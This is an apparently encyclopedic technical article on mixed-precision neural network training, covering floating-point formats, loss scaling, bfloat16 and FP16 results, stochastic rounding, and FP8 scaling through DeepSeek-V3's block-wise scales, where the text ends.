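# Mixed-precision training of neural networks: FP16, bfloat16 and FP8

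## Floating-point formats and what training loses with fewer bits

Mixed-precision training of a neural network does most of the arithmetic on short numbers, of 16, 8 or even 4 bits, and keeps longer ones, usually of 32 bits, for the few steps that need them. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, and training repeatedly adjusts them until the function's outputs fit a set of examples. For years nearly all of this ran in 32-bit arithmetic. *Mixed Precision Training* (Narang, Diamos and colleagues, 2017), from Baidu and NVIDIA, showed that 16 bits suffice for most of it. In the same year, Google put a different 16-bit format, bfloat16, into its training chips. Eight-bit training came with NVIDIA's Hopper generation of graphics processors (GPUs). *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (NVIDIA, 2025) describes a 12-billion-parameter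 language model that the company trained with most of the matrix arithmetic in 4 bits.

Numbers with fewer bits take less memory to store and less time to move and multiply. They also lose information, so using mixed precision well depends mostly on knowing where in a training run that loss does harm.

### Sign, exponent and mantissa

A floating-point number is scientific notation in base 2, packed into three bit fields: a sign bit S, an exponent field E and a mantissa field M. The exponent sets the number's size and the mantissa its fine detail. For a format with m mantissa bits, the value is

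v = (−1)^S × 2^(E − bias) × (1 + M / 2^m)

in the notation of Darvish Rouhani, Garegrat and colleagues (2023), in *OCP Microscaling Formats (MX) Specification*, an industry standard for short formats. The bias is a fixed offset that lets the field E, which is never negative itself, stand for negative powers of two. With e exponent bits it equals 2^(e−1) − 1.

FP16, the standard 16-bit format, has 10 mantissa bits and 5 exponent bits, which give it a bias of 15. The FP16 number nearest to π has E = 16 and M = 584, so its value is 2¹⁶⁻¹⁵ × (1 + 584/1024) = 3.140625.

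When E is 0, the formula drops the leading 1 and becomes (−1)^S × 2^(1 − bias) × M / 2^m. The numbers it gives are called subnormal. They fill the gap between zero and the smallest normal number, and they have fewer significant bits the closer they are to zero. In FP16, their magnitudes range from just below 2⁻¹⁴ down to 2⁻²⁴.

| Format | Sign, exponent, mantissa bits | Largest value | Smallest normal value | Spacing just above 1 |
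|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 1, 8, 23 | 3.40 × 10³⁸ | 2⁻¹²⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 2⁻²³ ≈ 0.00000012 |
| FP16 | 1, 5, 10 | 65,504 | 2⁻¹⁴ ≈ 0.000061 | 2⁻¹⁰ ≈ 0.00098 |
| bfloat16 | 1, 8, 7 | 3.39 × 10³⁸ | 2⁻¹²⁶ ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻³⁸ | 2⁻⁷ ≈ 0.0078 |
| E4M3 (8-bit) | 1, 4, 3 | 448 | 2⁻⁶ ≈ 0.016 | 2⁻³ = 0.125 |
| E5M2 (8-bit) | 1, 5, 2 | 57,344 | 2⁻¹⁴ ≈ 0.000061 | 2⁻² = 0.25 |
| E2M1 (4-bit) | 1, 2, 1 | 6 | 1 | 2⁻¹ = 0.5 |

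The names of the last three formats give their exponent and mantissa bits. E2M1 can represent only the magnitudes 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning* (Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues, 2022), a joint proposal by NVIDIA, Arm and Intel, introduced the two 8-bit formats, E5M2 and E4M3. E5M2 follows the usual conventions and is equivalent to FP16 with eight fewer mantissa bits. E4M3 has no infinity and reassigns most of the bit patterns for "not a number" to ordinary values, which raises its largest value from 240 to 448.

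A format's range is the span from its smallest to its largest magnitude, and it depends mainly on the number of exponent bits. Its precision is how closely its values lie together, which depends on the number of mantissa bits. In *Unit Scaling*, Blake, Orr and Luschi (2023) associate range with clipping error, which occurs when a value falls outside the range, and precision with rounding error, which occurs when a value falls between two neighbouring values of the format. FP16 and bfloat16 both use 16 bits, but FP16 has spacing eight times finer, while bfloat16 covers practically the whole range of FP32.

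The spacing between representable values also doubles at every power of two. FP16 values are 2⁻¹⁰ apart between 1 and 2 but 2 apart between 2,048 and 4,096, so FP16 cannot represent 2,049.

### One training step

Training repeats one step many thousands of times. In the forward pass, a batch of examples runs through the network layer by layer, and each layer's outputs, called activations, become the next layer's inputs. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the final outputs are. The backward pass applies the chain rule from the loss back towards the first layer to compute the gradients, which are the derivatives of the loss with respect to every activation and weight. The weight update then moves each weight a small distance against its gradient.

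The optimizer is the rule that updates the weights, and most optimizers keep some information, called the optimizer state, from one training step to the next. Adam and its variant AdamW, for example, keep two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square.

Most of the arithmetic sits in linear layers, which multiply their input by a matrix of weights. Let X be the input, with b rows (one per example or word fragment) and k columns, and let W be the weights, with k rows and n columns. Write G for a gradient. The layer then needs three matrix multiplications:

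- forward: Z = X W, the layer's output;
- backward, for the activations: G_X = G_Z Wᵀ, which goes on to the layer before;
- backward, for the weights: G_W = Xᵀ G_Z, which goes to the optimizer.

Each of the three matrix multiplications takes about 2 × b × k × n operations, half of them multiplications and half additions. The backward pass has two of the three, so it takes twice as many operations as the forward pass. Each entry of a result is a sum of products, with k terms in the forward pass, n in the activation gradient and b in the weight gradient. In large language models, these sums have thousands of terms or more. Computing the weight gradient requires the activations X, so they have to stay in memory until the backward pass reaches their layer.

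### What shorter numbers save

Storage shrinks in proportion to the number of bits per value. Twelve billion weights occupy 48 gigabytes in FP32, 24 in either 16-bit format, 12 in 8 bits and about 6 in 4 bits. Activations shrink in the same proportion, and Narang and colleagues point out that activations took up more of the memory than weights did in the training runs of their time. There is also less data to move between a chip's memory and its arithmetic units, and between the chips in a large training run.

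The gain in arithmetic can be larger still. To multiply two floating-point numbers, a chip adds their exponents and multiplies their mantissas, and the circuit that multiplies the mantissas grows roughly with the square of their length. Counting the implicit leading 1, FP32 has 24 significant bits, so a simple multiplier forms 24 × 24 = 576 one-bit products, compared with 64 for bfloat16 and 16 for E4M3. A chip designer can therefore fit many more short multipliers into the same area, but only chips that include them gain the speed. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, the generation after Hopper, do 8-bit matrix multiplications at twice the bfloat16 rate. They do 4-bit ones at four times the bfloat16 rate on the GB200 chip and six times on the GB300.

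These factors apply only to matrix multiplication. Operations that process each value separately spend most of their time reading and writing memory, so faster arithmetic speeds them up little. If matrix multiplication took 80% of a training step's time, making it four times faster would make the whole step 2.5 times faster.

### Underflow

Suppose the backward pass produces a gradient of 2⁻²⁷, about 0.0000000075. The smallest positive number in FP16 is 2⁻²⁴, eight times larger. Rounding to the nearest value turns any positive number below half of that (2⁻²⁵) into zero, so the gradient is lost. In bfloat16, whose normal range extends down to 2⁻¹²⁶, the same gradient is stored exactly.

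Gradients too small for FP16 to represent are common, and some of them affect training. Narang and colleagues recorded the activation gradients of an object-detection network, Multibox SSD, during FP32 training. Values below 2⁻²⁷ did not affect the result, but training diverged when FP16 turned values between 2⁻²⁷ and 2⁻²⁴ into zeros. Much of the upper end of FP16's range was unused, so multiplying the loss by a constant before the backward pass (loss scaling) can make such gradients large enough for FP16 to represent.

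Errors in one layer's gradients also spread to earlier layers, because each layer's gradients are computed from those of the layer after it. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a set of AI-written lecture notes, gives an extreme toy example of a 12-layer network deliberately built to have shrinking gradients. The gradients in the network's first layer average about 2.7 × 10⁻¹², and all of them become zero when converted to FP16, so that layer would never learn.

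The 8-bit and 4-bit formats have much narrower ranges. The smallest positive value in E4M3 is 2⁻⁹, and values above 448 overflow. Training in these formats depends on scale factors that bring each array of numbers into range.

### Lost updates and stochastic rounding

A number that a format can represent may still be lost when it is added to a larger one. For example, adding an update of 2⁻¹² to an FP16 weight of 1 leaves the weight unchanged. The update is a normal FP16 number, but the next FP16 value above 1 is 1 + 2⁻¹⁰. The exact sum, 1 + 2⁻¹², is only a quarter of the way there, so rounding to nearest returns 1. After 2,048 such updates, the weight is still 1 when it should be 1.5.

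Whether rounding erases an update depends on the ratio of the weight to the update. Narang and colleagues found that an FP16 update can be lost when the weight is about 2,048 times as large. Bfloat16 loses updates at smaller ratios. Its values just above 1 are 2⁻⁷ apart, so adding 2⁻⁸ (about 0.4%) or less to a weight of 1 leaves it unchanged. Bfloat16 therefore fixes FP16's underflow problem but makes lost updates more likely, and neither format can safely accumulate small changes with ordinary rounding. The common remedy is to keep a second copy of the weights, called the master weights, with more bits per value, and have the optimizer add its updates to that copy.

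Stochastic rounding is another way to keep small updates from being lost. Instead of always rounding to the nearer neighbour, the computer picks one at random. If x lies between neighbouring values a and b, it rounds up to b with probability (x − a) / (b − a) and otherwise down to a, so the average result is exactly x. For a small addend, the chance of rounding up is the addend divided by the spacing (Mikaitis, 2025, *Stochastic rounding*). In the example that is 2⁻¹² / 2⁻¹⁰, or one in four. After 2,048 updates, the weight will have moved up about 512 times and will typically be within 0.02 of 1.5.

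Stochastic rounding is noisier than rounding to nearest. Higham (2020), in *What is stochastic rounding*, notes that a single stochastic rounding can be off by up to the full gap between adjacent representable numbers, while rounding to nearest is never off by more than half that gap. Stochastic rounding still suits gradients, because their errors accumulate over many steps, and an unbiased error is then better than a smaller one that always points the same way. In the forward pass, the extra noise does more harm than good, according to the survey *What is New in Stochastic Rounding* by El Arar, Fasi and colleagues (2026). NVIDIA's 4-bit method accordingly uses stochastic rounding for gradients and rounding to nearest for weights and activations.

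Hardware only approximates the ideal rounding probabilities because it draws a limited number of random bits. With r bits, the smallest nonzero probability it can produce is 2^(−r), so a small enough addend can still be lost every time. El Arar and colleagues cite an analysis of sums of n terms in which the best trade-off between accuracy and the number of random bits is near r = ½ log₂ n, or six bits for 4,096 terms. NVIDIA's Blackwell and AMD's MI300 chips have instructions that round stochastically when converting FP32 numbers to shorter formats, and Google's Ironwood chip also supports stochastic rounding.

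### Sums that stop growing

The same effect can also distort the long sums inside a matrix multiplication. If 4,096 ones are added one at a time in FP16, with rounding to nearest after each addition, the running total stops at 2,048, half the correct answer. FP16 cannot represent 2,049, and the tie between 2,048 and 2,050 rounds to 2,048 because its last mantissa bit is zero. The total stops at 256 in bfloat16 and at 16 in E4M3.

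Numerical analysts have known about this problem since 1949, when Huskey and Hartree encountered it on the ENIAC, one of the first electronic computers. Wang, Choi and colleagues at IBM studied it for neural networks in *Training Deep Neural Networks with 8-bit Floating Point Numbers* (2018). They added random numbers with a mean of 1 in a 16-bit format with 6 exponent bits and 9 mantissa bits, and the total stopped growing at around 4,096 terms. Once the total reaches 4,096, the format's values are 8 apart, so adding a number below 4 leaves the total unchanged, and all of their numbers were below 4.

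The products in a real network have both signs and partly cancel, which keeps the running total smaller and the problem milder. The problem gets worse when the terms have a nonzero average or a few of them are very large, and Wang and colleagues identify both conditions as causes of failure in low-precision sums. Rounding errors can also matter when no total gets stuck. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) found that the 8-bit matrix units of Hopper GPUs keep only about 14 bits while adding. In a test with random matrices and sums of 4,096 products, the largest relative error was nearly 2%. The error arises because the units line up 32 products by their largest exponent, keep 13 fraction bits and cut off the rest, as *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) describes.

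One remedy is to add the numbers in groups. If the 4,096 ones are split into 64 groups of 64, and the 64 subtotals are then added together, FP16 gives exactly 4,096, because no addend is tiny next to the total it joins. Wang and colleagues used groups of this size. Stochastic rounding also helps, because its error bound, which holds with high probability, grows with the square root of the number of terms, while the worst-case bound for rounding to nearest grows with the number itself. For 4,096 terms, these factors are 64 and 4,096.

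### Short products, long sums

The simplest way to reduce the error in sums is to add in a longer format. The product of two FP16 numbers has at most 22 significant bits and FP32 has room for 24, so FP32 holds the product exactly. The additions still introduce rounding error, but in FP32 it is very small. The circuit for an addition grows roughly in proportion to its width, so long additions need much less circuitry than long multiplications would. Narang and colleagues found that some of their FP16 networks fell short of FP32 accuracy unless the sums ran in FP32. NVIDIA's Volta GPUs of that time already had units that multiplied in FP16 and added in FP32.

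The number of bits the longer format needs is less settled. With 8-bit inputs, a 32-bit adder takes up a significant part of the circuit, so Wang and colleagues tried 16 bits instead, using grouped sums in the matrix multiplications and stochastic rounding in the weight updates. They needed both techniques to come close to the accuracy of full FP32 training. In simulation, ResNet-50, an image classifier, had a test error of 28.28% with their method and 27.86% with FP32.

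In practice, mixed-precision training multiplies numbers in a short format but sums and stores updates in a longer one. This was true even in NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter run, which used 4-bit matrix multiplications. The multiplications produced results in bfloat16 or FP32, and the master weights, weight gradients and optimizer state stayed in FP32.

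## Training in 16 bits: FP16 with loss scaling, then bfloat16

In 2017, Narang and colleagues published a method that keeps weights, activations and gradients in FP16 and adds three safeguards: FP32 master weights, loss scaling, and accumulation in FP32. Earlier attempts at training in low-precision formats had mostly left the gradients in FP32 or lost accuracy on large image classifiers. The 2017 method used FP16 for both the forward and backward passes and left the learning rate and all other training settings unchanged.

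### Master weights and FP32 sums

Each training step starts by rounding a copy of the FP32 master weights to FP16 for the forward and backward passes. The optimizer then applies the weight gradients to the master weights in FP32, so an update too small to change an FP16 weight can still change the master weight.

Master weights also help with updates that are too small for FP16 to represent. An update is roughly the gradient multiplied by the learning rate, which is usually far below 1. Narang and colleagues trained a Mandarin speech recogniser on about 800 hours of speech, with and without master weights. About 5% of its weight gradients were below 2⁻²⁴ even before multiplication by the learning rate. With master weights, the model matched FP32 training, but when the optimizer updated the FP16 weights directly, accuracy fell by 80% in relative terms. The researchers note that not every network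 needs master weights.

With the extra copy, each weight takes up six bytes instead of the four in plain FP32 training, or 50% more memory. Total memory use still fell by roughly half, because activations took up most of it.

The sums inside each matrix multiplication run in FP32, and the chip rounds only the finished result to FP16 before writing it to memory. Long sums elsewhere in the network, such as the averages in normalisation layers, also run in FP32. This doesn't slow these layers down, because their speed is limited by memory traffic.

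### Why one factor scales every gradient

Loss scaling multiplies the loss L by a factor S before the backward pass. For any weight w, the derivative of the scaled loss is

∂(S × L)/∂w = S × ∂L/∂w,

so every gradient grows by the same factor. The layer formulas give the same result step by step. If the gradient arriving at a linear layer is S × G_Z instead of G_Z, then

- (S × G_Z) Wᵀ = S × G_X, which goes on to the layer before;
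- Xᵀ (S × G_Z) = S × G_W, which goes to the optimizer.

The functions between linear layers behave the same way, because their backward step multiplies the incoming gradient by a derivative evaluated at forward-pass values. Loss scaling does not change the forward pass, so every gradient from the loss back to the first layer is scaled by the same factor S, and the backward pass needs no extra operations.

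Scaling the loss by 8 (2³) raises a gradient of 2⁻²⁷ to 2⁻²⁴, the smallest positive FP16 number. A number that small has only one significant bit. Raising the same gradient to 2⁻¹⁴, where FP16 has its full precision, would take a factor of 2¹³, or 8,192. The object detector Multibox SSD matched FP32 training with a factor of 8, so coarse values were evidently good enough for it.

Before the update, the optimizer must divide the weight gradients by S in FP32, because the small gradients would underflow again in FP16. Narang and colleagues recommend dividing right after the backward pass, before any step that depends on the size of the gradients, such as clipping them to a maximum, so that no other setting has to change.

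### What the 2017 experiments found

Loss scaling mattered for only some networks. The table shows four of the comparisons by Narang and colleagues; all the FP16 runs used master weights.

| Network and task | FP32 | FP16, no loss scaling | FP16, loss scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, image classification (accuracy) | 75.92% | 76.04% | not needed |
| Faster R-CNN, object detection (mean average precision) | 69.1% | 68.6% | 69.7% |
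| Multibox SSD, object detection (mean average precision) | 76.9% | diverged | 77.1% |
| bigLSTM, language model (training perplexity) | baseline | worse after 300,000 steps | matched with a factor of 128 |

Five other ImageNet classifiers also matched FP32 without loss scaling. The bigLSTM result shows that short tests can miss problems, because the FP16 run looked fine for 300,000 steps before it went wrong.

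In several cases, FP16 gave slightly better results than FP32. The error rate of the full Mandarin model, for example, fell from 15.82% to 15.01%. Narang and colleagues suggest that the rounding may act as a regulariser, which keeps a network from fitting its training examples too closely. But most of the differences are small enough to be chance. In their translation experiments, even FP32 runs with identical settings differed noticeably from one another.

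On Volta GPUs, individual operations ran two to six times faster than in FP32 when arithmetic or memory traffic was the bottleneck. The paper gives no speed-up figure for whole training runs, because the software was still at an early stage.

### Adjusting the factor automatically

The runs that needed loss scaling used a constant factor between 8 and about 32,000. The user had to find this factor by trial, or measure the gradients and choose one that kept the largest gradient below 65,504. Narang and colleagues proposed automatic adjustment only as future work. In *Adaptive Loss Scaling for Mixed Precision Training* (2019), Zhao, Vogel and Ahmed credit the usual algorithm for this, called backoff, to 2018 work by Kuchaiev and colleagues.

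The version in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, works as follows, with default values from PyTorch's *Source code for torch.cuda.amp.grad_scaler*.

1. Start with S = 2¹⁶ = 65,536.
2. Multiply the loss by S and run the backward pass.
3. Divide the weight gradients by S and check them for infinities and invalid values, which are signs of overflow.
4. If there are any, skip the weight update and halve S.
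5. If there are none, update the weights as usual. After 2,000 clean steps in a row, double S.

If the largest gradient is 10, it overflows at S = 65,536 and at each lower value until S reaches 4,096, so the run loses its first four updates. After 2,000 steps without overflow, the algorithm tries 8,192, the gradient overflows once, and S returns to 4,096. Skipping about one update in 2,000 does little harm, whereas applying a single infinite gradient would permanently ruin the weights.

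Zhao and colleagues object that backoff is trial and error and that one factor cannot suit all layers, since gradients near the input tend to be smaller. They compute a separate factor for each layer. If the products of a layer's weights and gradients follow a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ, the factor

β = 2⁻²⁴ / (σ × √2 × erf⁻¹(T))

keeps the share of products that underflow at T, where erf⁻¹ is the inverse of the error function. They set T to 0.001, which makes β about 0.00005/σ. A layer with products ten times smaller therefore gets a factor ten times larger. The price is that the computer has to keep measuring the mean and variance of weights and gradients.

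They also argue that an unnecessarily large factor increases rounding error. It does increase the absolute error, but dividing by S shrinks that error along with the gradient. A larger factor does no harm when S is a power of two and nothing overflows, as Narang and colleagues had pointed out.

Loss scaling also complicates the software for large runs, according to *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025). All the machines must agree on whether an overflow occurred before any of them can update its weights.

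### Bfloat16: the range of FP32 in 16 bits

Bfloat16 has as many exponent bits as FP32, which makes loss scaling unnecessary. *A Study of BFLOAT16 for Deep Learning Training* (Kalamkar, Mudigere and colleagues, 2019) reports that Google's training systems DistBelief and TensorFlow first used the format to halve the volume of weights and activations that machines exchanged during training. It suits that purpose because conversion is simple. The first 16 bits of an FP32 number form a bfloat16 number, and appending 16 zeros turns it back into FP32.

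Google then built the format into the second and third generations of its Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), a chip for neural networks. These chips multiply in bfloat16 and accumulate in FP32. In *BFloat16* (2019), Wang and Kanwar of Google explain the choice. In the company's experience, neural networks were far more sensitive to the size of the exponent than to the size of the mantissa. Because bfloat16's exponent is the same size as FP32's, existing models could switch to it almost unchanged and without loss scaling. Bfloat16 multipliers were also about half the size of FP16 multipliers and an eighth the size of FP32 ones.

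The size claim roughly agrees with the rule that a multiplier grows with the square of the number of significant bits, which gives 8² = 64 for bfloat16, 11² = 121 for FP16 and 24² = 576 for FP32. A bfloat16 multiplier should therefore be 53% of the size of an FP16 one and a ninth of the size of an FP32 one. The rule doesn't cover the FP32 adder that both 16-bit formats also need.

Besides having a shorter mantissa, bfloat16 on TPUs differs from FP32 by turning subnormal numbers into zero, according to Google Cloud's *Improve your model's performance with bfloat16*. This affects only magnitudes below 2⁻¹²⁶, far smaller than the gradients that mattered in the FP16 experiments.

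Kalamkar and colleagues, from Intel and Facebook, tested whether bfloat16 could match FP32 without changing any settings. They had no bfloat16 hardware, so they emulated the format in software that rounded FP32 numbers to the nearest bfloat16 value, set the lower 16 bits to zero and passed the result to ordinary FP32 arithmetic. ResNet-50 reached 75.7% accuracy in both formats. AlexNet, an older image classifier, reached 57.2% with bfloat16 and 57.4% with FP32. A German-to-English translation model scored 29.3 in both. The emulation is good evidence about accuracy, since it reproduces the rounding of the inputs exactly, but it cannot measure speed. Some networks kept part of their layers in FP32, and the weight updates used FP32 master weights.

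Wang and Kanwar report that bfloat16 sped up Google's reference models for TPUs by 4% to 47%, with a geometric mean of 13.9%. The gains probably come from storing more of the numbers in 16 bits, which reduces memory traffic, and not from faster multiplication. TPUs already multiplied in bfloat16 by default, even when a program stored its numbers in FP32, so the baseline already used multipliers an eighth of the size of FP32 ones.

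### Doing without FP32 weights

Bfloat16's coarse spacing makes lost updates more likely, and Wang and Kanwar advised users to keep weights and gradients in FP32 and store only activations in bfloat16.

Zamirai, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting BFloat16 Training*, tested whether the FP32 weights were necessary. They simulated training with weights, optimizer state, activations and gradients all in bfloat16, keeping FP32 only for the sums inside the arithmetic units. With ordinary rounding, the accuracy of ResNet-50 fell from 75.70% to 67.10%, and that of BERT, a language model, fell from 84.26% to 77.53% on a test of logical inference. BERT recovered fully, to 84.34%, when they returned only the weights to 32 bits, which showed that rounding in the weight update had caused the whole loss.

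They also proved, for a simplified class of problems, that training with ordinary rounding stops short of the best weights w*. All updates vanish once the distance from w* is at most

ε / (αL + ε) × (the smallest magnitude among the entries of w*).

Here α is the learning rate, L is an upper bound on how fast the gradient can change, and ε is half the gap between 1 and the next larger number the format can represent, which is 2⁻⁸ for bfloat16. A lower learning rate makes the fraction larger, so training stops earlier, even though a lower one normally brings training closer to the optimum.

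Two techniques repaired most or all of the damage. Stochastic rounding of the updated weights matched FP32 on five of seven tasks and came close on ResNet-50, with 75.45%. Kahan summation, a method from numerical analysis, matched FP32 on all seven. It stores a second bfloat16 number c next to each weight w to keep track of what rounding has removed. For each update u, the computer calculates

- y = u − c, the update corrected for the earlier error;
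- s = w + y, rounded to bfloat16, which becomes the new weight;
- c = (s − w) − y, the new error.

If a weight of 1 receives repeated updates of 2⁻¹⁰, an eighth of the spacing, the first four leave the weight at 1 and accumulate in c. The fifth takes the accumulated amount past the midpoint, and the weight rounds up to 1 + 2⁻⁷. This is three updates too far, so c now holds the excess. The next three updates cancel it, leaving the weight exactly right after eight updates.

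Kahan summation needs 32 bits per weight, compared with 48 for master weights plus a 16-bit copy. Stochastic rounding needs only 16.

### FP16 returns in reinforcement learning

GPUs gained bfloat16 with NVIDIA's Ampere generation, and it became the standard format for pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns from text. In October 2025, Qi and colleagues argued that FP16 was better than bfloat16 for reinforcement learning, a later phase in which the model generates answers to problems, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

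Two programs usually share this work. A fast inference engine such as vLLM generates the answers, and a training program recomputes their probabilities to obtain gradients. Both use the same weights but perform operations in a different order and round at different points, so their probabilities differ slightly. The gradient formula is correct only for answers sampled from the training program's probabilities, so this mismatch biases the gradient, and the bias can build up until the model's performance collapses.

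The three extra mantissa bits of FP16 shrink these disagreements. Qi and colleagues found them about 24 times smaller in FP16 than in bfloat16, measured over whole answers from a 1.5-billion-parameter model. They then trained the model on 1,460 mathematics problems that it could already solve between 20% and 80% of the time, so a sound method should approach 100% accuracy on them. In bfloat16, a standard algorithm peaked at 73% in one software framework and 84% in another, then collapsed. The best published correction reached 95% in bfloat16, while FP16 training reached 99%. Running the inference engine in FP32 also stabilized bfloat16 training, but it made inference nearly three times slower.

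Other papers have confirmed that FP16 reduces the mismatch, but not all found that it improves the final model. In *Relax* (2026), FP16 lowered the average disagreement in a 4-billion-parameter model from 0.0122 to 0.0016 and rewards rose sooner, but both formats ended at about the same reward. *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) associates FP16 with more stable training and less loss of variety in the model's answers.

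There is less support for the claim that precision is the root cause of the collapse. In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) saw a run collapse in FP16 much as it had in bfloat16. Training stabilised in both formats when they lowered the learning rate shortly after the model's answers suddenly grew longer. They tested FP16 in only one experiment, but it shows that FP16 is not always enough to prevent collapse.

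It is not always necessary either. Ke, Cai and Wang (2026), in *Where Rounding Happens Matters*, traced the collapse to places where one program rounds an intermediate result to bfloat16 and the other keeps it in FP32. The difference arises when a compiler merges several operations into one. Training was stable when both programs used the compiler or neither did, and collapsed when only one did. Keeping FP32 values in just one part of the training program, the calculation that encodes word positions, prevented collapse in all four models they tested and added at most about 2% to the computing time for training. Yet this change reduced the initial disagreement by only 3% to 22% in the three models where they measured it, so the size of the mismatch cannot be the whole explanation.

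Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues (2026) reached a similar result at NVIDIA in *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*. In their runs, bfloat16 training collapsed only when vLLM's compiler optimisations were on, and turning them off added less than 2% to the running time. But models still learned more slowly in bfloat16 than in FP16, even when they made the two programs' probabilities match bit for bit.

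They attribute this to the rounding of the master weights. Reinforcement learning updates are very small, about 10⁻⁶ per step. The median weight in their 1.5-billion-parameter model was 0.025. At that size, the bfloat16 copy changes only after the master weight has moved by more than 6.1 × 10⁻⁵, which takes about 60 steps in the same direction. The FP16 copy changes after a move of 7.6 × 10⁻⁶, or about eight steps. Smaller weights change sooner, but after the first four steps only 1.16% of the weights had changed in bfloat16, compared with 9.21% in FP16. In simulated formats with bfloat16's exponent and 8, 9 or 10 mantissa bits, the model learned faster with each added bit, and with 10 bits it learned as fast as in FP16.

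Doubling the learning rate closed the gap too, but the model then drifted about 1.5 times as far from its starting point, which other research links to forgetting earlier skills. Stochastically rounding the master weights to bfloat16 closed the gap without the extra drift in models of 1.5, 14 and 30 billion parameters.

This matters most for very large models, where FP16's narrow range is again a problem. According to PyTorch, most models pretrained in bfloat16 cannot operate within FP16's limit of 65,504. The successful FP16 runs with models of up to 30 billion parameters are exceptions, but Qi and colleagues themselves expected overflow to be a difficulty at extreme sizes. In preliminary tests with a 397-billion-parameter model, Nazemi and colleagues found that FP16 overflowed frequently even with a loss-scaling factor of only 1,024. Each overflow meant skipping an update and wasting the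 answers generated for it. Their early results on the same model suggest that stochastic rounding speeds up learning in both bfloat16 and 8-bit formats, which have even fewer mantissa bits.

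## Training in 8 bits on Hopper GPUs, and the move to 4 bits

Eight bits allow only 256 patterns, too few for one format to have both the range that gradients need and the precision that weights and activations need. Micikevicius and colleagues therefore recommend E4M3 for weights and activations and E5M2 for gradients. The two formats are known as FP8. NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs can multiply numbers in both formats, in theory at twice the bfloat16 rate.

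### How E4M3 reaches 448

The extra range comes from the highest exponent value, which most formats reserve for infinity and "not a number". In E4M3, eight bit patterns for each sign have this exponent. Only the last means "not a number", and the other seven represent 256, 288, 320, 352, 384, 416 and 448. E5M2 already has ample range and would gain only three values from the same change.

In training, the conversion to E4M3 normally caps larger numbers at 448.

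### Per-tensor scaling

Loss scaling multiplies all gradients by the same factor, which is enough for FP16. Some networks need more than that in FP8, because no single factor brings all their arrays into range. Per-tensor scaling gives each array its own factor, chosen so that the largest entry lands near the top of the format. If the largest magnitude in X is a, the factor is s_X = 448 / a. The computer multiplies X and W by their factors, rounds both to FP8 (written Q below), multiplies the matrices and divides the factors out again:

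Z ≈ Q(s_X X) Q(s_W W) / (s_X s_W).

The division happens once per entry of Z, after thousands of multiplications, so it costs very little.

Micikevicius and colleagues tested a single shared exponent bias in a 1.3-billion-parameter language model already trained in bfloat16. It was accurate enough when only the inputs of matrix multiplications were in E4M3. When they also converted the residual connections, which carry values around a layer and add them to its output, no shared bias was accurate enough. With the standard bias, perplexity (the exponential of the loss, so lower is better) rose from 10.19 to 12.59.

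To find the largest entry, the software must read the whole array before converting it. Many FP8 programs avoid this by estimating the maximum from earlier training steps. If the estimate is too low, some entries overflow. FP16 training skips the weight update after an overflow, but overflows are much more likely in FP8's narrow range, so skipping would lose too many updates. If a model had 500 scaled arrays and each overflowed independently in one step out of 2,000, about 22% of steps would contain an overflow. Capping the values at 448 introduces an error but lets the update go ahead.

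### Simulated tests up to 175 billion parameters

Micikevicius and colleagues trained image classifiers, translation models and language models in FP8 with the same settings as in 16 bits. Of 13 image classifiers, only MobileNet v2 fell short of its 16-bit accuracy by more than the usual variation between runs, reaching 71.04% instead of 71.65%. The results for GPT-style language models were also close to those in 16 bits.

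| Parameters | Perplexity, 16-bit | Perplexity, FP8 |
|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 19.14 | 19.24 |
| 1.3 billion | 10.62 | 10.66 |
| 5 billion | 8.94 | 8.98 |
| 22 billion | 7.21 | 7.24 |
| 175 billion | 6.65 | 6.68 |

The figures for the largest model are from 75% of the way through training, because the bfloat16 run had not finished. The researchers attributed the differences to noise, but FP8 was slightly worse at all five sizes, which suggests a small but real drop in quality. Converted from perplexity to loss, the gaps are between about 0.16% and 0.24%.

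The tests only simulated FP8 in software, which rounded the inputs of each matrix multiplication to FP8 values, converted them back to FP16 or bfloat16 and did the arithmetic in that format. This reproduces the rounding of the inputs but not the arithmetic of real FP8 hardware, so the tests could not have detected that Hopper's 8-bit units keep only about 14 bits while adding.

### What one outlier does to a tensor

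Per-tensor scaling works badly when a few entries are far larger than the rest. When the largest entry is scaled to 448, E4M3 has full precision down to its smallest normal number, 2⁻⁶, which is 1/28,672 of the maximum. Smaller entries lose mantissa bits, and those below 2⁻¹⁰, or 1/458,752 of the maximum, round to zero.

If the largest activation in an array is 1,000, for example, every entry below about 0.035 loses precision and every entry below about 0.0022 rounds to zero. Without the outlier, the same small entries might have fitted well within the format's range. Large language models produce such outliers in their activations, and a single one sets the scale for millions of other numbers.

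### DeepSeek-V3's finer scales

The Chinese company DeepSeek dealt with this by using many more scale factors. Its DeepSeek-V3 model has 671 billion parameters but, as a mixture-of-experts model, uses only 37 billion of them for each token, or word fragment. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, activations have one scale for every 128 consecutive values of a token, and weights have one for every 128 × 128 block. An activation outlier of 1,000 therefore affects only the 127 other values that share its scale. Training was unstable when DeepSeek also grouped activations into square blocks.

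The smaller groups also made E5M2 unnecessary. Values within a group differ less in size than values across a whole array, so DeepSeek could use E4M3 for gradients too and gain a mantissa bit. DeepSeek computed each scale from the current values instead of estimating it from earlier steps.

Finer scales complicate the matrix multiplication. With per-tensor scaling, the factors are the same for every product in a sum and can be divided out at the end. With one scale per 128 values, they change along the sum, so each group of 128 products needs its own correction:

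z = Σ over groups g of [1 / (s_g t_g)] × (sum of the 128 scaled products in g),

where s_g and t_g are the scales of the activations and weights in that group. Hopper's matrix units could not apply such scales themselves. DeepSeek therefore copied the partial sum to the GPU's ordinary arithmetic units after every 128 products, applied the scales there and added the result to an FP32 total.

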